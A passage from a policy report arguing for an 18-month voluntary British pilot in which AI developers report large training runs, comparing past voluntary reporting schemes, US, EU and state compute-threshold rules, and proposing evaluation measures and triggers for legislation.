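| Nuclear field trials | A few willing states | Talks on new rules already planned | Agreed limits on access | Inspectors on site | Yes, after about four years |
| American aviation | More than 2 million reports | Binding rules already in force | Anonymity and relief from penalties | Few, beyond a telephone call | The system itself stayed voluntary |

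High participation did not guarantee useful information. The greenhouse-gas registry had many participants because it required little and let them choose what else to report. The nuclear trials had few participants but gave inspectors direct access, and they had the clearest influence on later rules. This supports a small compute pilot with a fixed reporting form and access to records over a large one that lets each company decide what to send.

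The threat of law worked best when the law had a set date or was already in force. The nuclear hosts knew that governments were waiting for the results, and aircraft pilots knew what could happen if they didn't report. EPA had the power to demand information about nanomaterials, but companies had no reason to expect it to use that power soon, and the rule took nine years.

None of these schemes is a very close match for AI companies, and some of the differences favour a pilot scheme for reporting compute. Defra and EPA had to find companies they had never heard of, many of them small, whereas officials would already know the handful of developers that train the largest models. But a single missing developer could account for the largest training run of the year, while NASA can learn almost as much about a confusing runway without reports from a hundred of the pilots who use it.

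The larger difference is that the volunteers mostly described things that already existed or had already happened. They gave existing data to the nanomaterial schemes, reported past emissions to the registry and reported past mistakes to the aviation system. In a compute pilot, companies would also be asked for their plans. Some binding rules in these fields do require advance notice. American chemical companies must notify EPA before they start making a new substance, and states with an Additional Protocol must declare their nuclear plans for the next ten years.

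The nuclear trials also had advantages that an AI pilot would lack. Canada and Sweden were not building weapons, so they gave up little by admitting inspectors, and they had strong reason to want the same checks on other countries. An AI developer would be reporting on its main business while its competitors might report nothing. Canada and Sweden had also been subject to binding inspections for years, so the trials extended a system that already worked, whereas Britain has no such system for compute.

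AI companies also move much faster than any of these schemes did. The EPA knew in January 2009 that most nanomaterials on the market were missing from its files, but it took eight years to require reports on them. In the same amount of time, OpenAI went from its first GPT model, released in 2018, to GPT-6 Astra.

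## How would a pilot turn into binding rules?

For about a year, American developers had a legal duty to report their largest training runs. President Biden's order of October 2023 gave the Department of Commerce 90 days to start collecting the information under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. The department sent companies a survey in early 2024 and later described it as a pilot. The United States therefore also tried out its questions first, but on companies that had to answer. The department never published the answers.

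### Quarterly notices in the United States

In September, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) proposed a permanent version, which would have covered all American people and organisations, including universities and the foreign branches of companies. Anyone planning a training run above 10²⁶ operations within six months would have had to email the department on the next of these dates: 15 January, 15 April, 15 July or 15 October. The department would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer.

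The questions had to cover the company's training plans, the security of the training process, who held the model weights and how they protected them, and the results of red-team tests. Officials could add questions about safety or national security. The list did not include the FLOP total, so a company had to reveal that a run was above 10²⁶ FLOP but not by how much, unless officials asked.

The fixed dates would have worked well for companies that plan early. Suppose the company in the mock report had planned a run on the same dates, 1 to 26 April, but ten times as large, so that the rule applied. If it had decided by 15 January, officials would have had 76 days' notice, far more than the month in the 2023 British design. If it had decided on 20 January, its notice would have been due on 15 April, two weeks into the run, and its answers no earlier than 15 May, 19 days after the run ended.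 The department could have avoided this delay by also requiring a notice whenever a company's plans changed.

The proposal also kept the order's duty to report any cluster with a peak speed above 10²⁰ operations per second. At 40 per cent utilisation, a cluster of that size could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. After filing a report, a company with nothing new to add would have had to confirm this in each of the next seven quarters. It could then have stopped filing until it had new plans.

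The proposal dropped the 2023 order's much lower threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The order had set that threshold because a small model of this kind could be dangerous. Under the proposal, developers of these models would have had nothing to report.

Republican critics objected that Congress had not written the Defense Production Act for supervising commercial software. Companies could also reasonably complain that they would not know in advance what officials might ask. Because the reporting duty rested on a president's order, President Trump could end it by revoking that order, which he did on his first day in office in January 2025. At that point no one outside government had learned whether the reports were useful, and the department never made the rule final.

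### Notification in Europe

The European duty has lasted longer because it is in a statute. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model reaching 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that ignore the duty up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million.

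According to Business Standard, the Act requires more than a notice from companies whose models pose "systemic risks". They must also assess and reduce those risks, test the models against attack, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a model above the threshold poses such risks, though a company can try to persuade the Commission that its model is an exception.

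The European Commission's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they are complying with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign agree to record a model's training compute, training time and energy use on a standard form, and to give the form to the Commission's AI Office if it asks. They also agree to send the office a report on a model's risks by the time they launch it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed in 2025. Meta refused, but it still has to notify the Commission of its largest models. The EU made notification compulsory but let companies choose how to comply with the other requirements.

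Notification is already law in the EU, so a pilot can't be a first step towards it there. Any company that sells very large models there has to count its compute, so British officials would learn little by asking it to practise. But the company sends its notice to Brussels, and British officials have no right to see it.

A pilot could still add to the European requirements. The European deadline allows a company to give notice after training has begun, so a month's warning before training would be new. The notice must show that the model meets the threshold, but it need not forecast what the model will be able to do or give the address of the data centre. The Act covers models that companies place on the European market, so a model that a company keeps for its own research may fall outside it. No European rule requires a company to report regularly how it divides all its compute. A British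 pilot that started now should accept a copy of the European notice and focus on these additions.

### American state laws

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use compute differently, to determine which developers they cover. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei listed both, along with Illinois's SB 315, as transparency laws that Anthropic had supported. SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same compute threshold and also requires safety frameworks and incident reports.

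Both states use compute to determine which developers the law covers, but neither requires a developer to give the state a FLOP figure or say when it is starting a run. Officials in California could read all of a company's filings without learning that it was training a new model.

Utah nearly passed a similar law. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), HB 286, sponsored by Republican Doug Fiefia, passed a House committee without dissent. It died in the state senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill.

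| Rule | Compute threshold | What companies have to provide | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| President Biden's order (2023) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for biological models | Training plans, protection of weights, test results | Ended in January 2025 |
| Department of Commerce proposal (2024) | 10²⁶ | Quarterly notice of plans, then answers to questions | Never became final |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notice within two weeks | In force, with fines since August |
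| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Safety framework, incident reports, summaries of internal risks | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Safety framework, incident reports | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| Utah HB 286 | 10²⁶ | Safety plan, incident reports | Died in the state senate |
| FRONTIER Act | 10²⁶ | Summaries of internal risks, among other duties | In Congress, under revision |

### What the developers asked for in November

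On 30 November 2026 the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for limits on AI, but only Anthropic's leader, Amodei (2026), asked for a law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he rejected a full stop to development as "both infeasible and undesirable". He wanted legislation to include risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI systems can improve their successors, and a way to hold back the most capable models until safety measures catch up.

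According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* (2026), companies would have to assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, not only before they sell it. After training, they would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. It may again postpone pre-training its next model if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

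UA.News reports that Amodei thinks only a law can secure compliance across the industry. According to the Greek site InfoCom, his reason is that a single company could endanger the public by abandoning its voluntary commitments. A reporting pilot depends less on every company complying. If one company stops reporting, officials still have the other companies' reports, but if one company trains a dangerous model without safeguards, the others' caution may not help much.

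Most of the five elements would need a duty to report compute, though none of them is such a duty. A regulator can't enforce a risk assessment before training unless it knows that training is about to start. The waiting period would presumably run from the end of training, so someone would have to report that date too. The Decoder reports that the legal framework Anthropic proposed in June would require companies to file a risk report at least every six months. Seven runs as long as the one in the mock report could fit between two such reports. A training run report would be one of the least burdensome parts of Amodei's system, and a regulator could use it before the rest was ready.

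In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable "superintelligence" (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people, and offer a starting point for shared safety standards. UA.News points out that OpenAI did not explain what role the government would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The proposal is closer to an agreement among developers than to a call for legislation.

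Anthropic may not push hard for what its chief executive wrote. Under a draft bill the company circulated in October, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, praised the November essay but noted that the draft was the only federal bill Anthropic had backed, and that it did none of what the essay describes. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes his prediction that the company will keep opposing strong laws. He said he would love to be wrong, and suggested that somebody write the bill Amodei describes and see whether Anthropic supports it.

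Other critics think Anthropic wants too much regulation. HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) repeats a claim that the October draft defined frontier models as those trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, about a hundredth of what the largest models now take. The article doesn't include the draft's text, so the claim is hard to confirm. If it is true, the low threshold would be a small burden if developers only had to file a short notice, but a much larger one if regulators could block training. A law with both provisions should set a separate threshold for each.

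### The bills in Congress

The leading federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would cover only developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. Its original text would also have stopped states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. A state rule requiring notice of training runs doesn't clearly belong to any of these three areas, though a court might count it as risk transparency. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, published a summary of a revised version that lets stricter state laws survive. The full text was not yet public.

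Industry groups want a single national standard. Fiefia, who wants to legislate on the subject in Utah, fears that Congress will stop the states from acting and then act too slowly itself. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said of one proposal to override state laws for that long, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections and take control in January 2027. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put their majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats would need four Republican votes. President Trump opposes binding rules, and Wiblin explains in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that overriding his veto takes 67 votes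 in the Senate and 290 in the House. That would require 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

Wiblin expects this to be hard for a strong AI bill, but he sees signs that incident reporting and whistleblower protection could win very large majorities. He also suggests using legislation that Congress has to pass anyway. A requirement to give notice of large training runs is about as modest as incident reporting, so it could plausibly go into the same bill. A British government shouldn't count on this, but it should write its reporting form so that American officials could use it.

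### Caps on research compute

A few proposals for legal limits on training build on compute reports. Dean and Larsen would combine their compute allocation disclosures with a cap that keeps capabilities work below 15 per cent of a company's compute. They estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by about a year. They think this would probably not be enough to prevent a disaster, and they would use the year to arrange something more durable.

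Officials would still need reports on single runs under a cap. A company with 100,000 H100s that was limited to 15 per cent of its compute would have 33 million chip-hours over three months, more than twice what the mock run needs. Under the same cap, a developer with a million H100s could perform 4.7 × 10²⁶ operations in that time at 40 per cent utilisation, close to the estimate for all of Grok 4's training. Without reports on single runs, officials would know that research had slowed overall but not that a very large model was due in the summer.

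Amodei considered limits on compute but preferred to let an agency block models that pass a capability threshold without adequate protection. Nobody has agreed on the thresholds, and Pankit Desai, who runs a cybersecurity company, says in Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation* that blocking can't be enforced until those thresholds exist. Fist and colleagues would also use a threshold, encouraging companies to move resources away from the riskiest research only once automated AI research had reached a dangerous level. They aren't sure that the benefits of slowing down outweigh the drawbacks.

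A bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar goes much further. Common Dreams reports that it would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules exist. Enforcing even a ban would require some way to find large training runs, so supporters of very different policies could use the same reports.

Dean and Larsen argue that a later law will be quicker to write and will work better if companies have already built and tested a disclosure process. This was the main argument for a pilot in 2023 and still is in 2026. But it holds only if officials record what they learn and ministers act on it. The American nanomaterials programme shows how long that can take when nobody has set a deadline.

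### Eighteen months, then a decision

A British pilot should have a fixed end date, and 18 months seems about right. Officials would see about 15 runs and 60 filings in that time, based on the ten runs and 40 filings a year assumed earlier. A longer trial would give them more data, but some of it would describe training methods that developers had already abandoned.

The government could publish its measures of success before the first filing, commission an evaluation after 12 months and publish it after 15. Ministers would announce whether they would legislate on the day the pilot ended. If they chose to, the companies would agree to keep reporting on the same terms for up to another year while Parliament considered the bill. Otherwise, officials would receive no reports in the months when members of parliament were most interested in them. The one-year limit would prevent the pilot from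 continuing for years.

The measures should be few enough for one person to keep up to date. The results in the middle column come from the mock report, and the targets are only suggestions:

| Measure | Result in the mock report | Possible target |
|---|---|---|
| Days of notice before training | 31 | At least 30 for four runs in five |
| Final compute divided by first forecast | 1.13 | Between 0.77 and 1.3 for most runs |
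| Final hacking score minus first forecast | 22 percentage points | Smaller for each company's second model |
| Officials' hours per filing | Unknown | No more than 120 |
| Confirmed leaks | None | None |
| Decisions that officials changed because of a report | None recorded | At least one for every three runs |

The limit is 120 hours per filing because three officials who each work 1,600 hours a year have 4,800 hours to divide among 40 filings. Companies should record their own hours too, since their costs will matter to Parliament and outsiders can only guess at them.

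Companies could meet some of these targets without providing useful information. A developer could make its compute forecast look accurate by giving a very wide range, so the evaluators should also record the width of each range. The notice target should exclude runs that a company brought forward for a good reason.

Fifteen runs are also too few for firm conclusions. If companies gave a month's notice for 12 of them, they would meet the target exactly, but their long-run rate could be anywhere from about 52 to 96 per cent. Sixty filings without a leak would be reassuring but not conclusive, because a scheme that leaks one filing in 20 would have about a 5 per cent chance of the same result.

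Changed decisions matter most but are the easiest to exaggerate, because an official who has read a report can always say that it influenced the testing plan. To prevent this, the team could write down its plans for each company before it opens a filing, then note any changes afterwards. In the mock report, the mid-run update of 13 April might lead officials to book a hacking specialist for June. If they had already booked one, the update would not count as having changed a decision.

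Someone outside the pilot team should do the evaluation. The National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, is independent and used to handling confidential papers, but it would need to borrow people who understand AI training. The published evaluation should give the result for every measure, including any target the pilot missed.

### What should trigger a law, and what should end the scheme

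Ministers will find it easier to explain away a poor result if they haven't said beforehand what they would do about it. They could publish something like this at the start:

| What the evaluation finds | What ministers do |
|---|---|
| Reports changed decisions, but a large developer declined or left | Introduce a bill |
| Reports changed decisions, and every invited company took part | Renew the pilot once, with a bill drafted in case a company leaves |
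| Reports arrived on time but changed almost nothing | Close the pilot, or keep only the fields that testers used |
| Fewer than three companies reported | Close the pilot and decide about a law on other evidence |
| The European notices contained everything useful | Close the pilot and ask companies for copies |
| Officials leaked or misused a report | Stop new filings until an outside review is complete |

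If hardly anyone reports, that shows companies saw little benefit in joining. It isn't evidence about what officials could have done with their reports. Supporters of a law will still call low turnout proof that the government has to compel companies, and opponents will call it proof that nobody needs the reports, but neither conclusion follows.

If officials discover that a participating company has hidden a run above the threshold, ministers should have to tell Parliament within 60 days whether they will legislate, without waiting for the evaluation. Ministers would learn more about the limits of a voluntary scheme from one hidden run than from a year of punctual filings.

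A new government could drop a promise to introduce a bill. Parliament could instead pass a short act at the start that creates the reporting duty but does not bring it into force. Ministers could then bring it into force through regulations, with a vote in both houses, if the published conditions were met. This would make the threat of a law credible from the first day, which should bring in some companies that would otherwise wait. However, the pilot could no longer start immediately, because the act would need parliamentary time.

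A British act could reach American developers mainly through their offices and customers in Britain, as European law does through the European market. It should penalise false reports and protect employees who reveal a hidden run, because a voluntary scheme can do neither by itself. Ministers would also need the power to change the compute threshold by regulation.

People who fear licensing would have good reason to distrust an act that ministers can activate later. Parliament could address this by limiting the powers it grants to requiring notices and answers to follow-up questions. A government that wanted to refuse permission for a training run would then need Parliament to pass a separate law.
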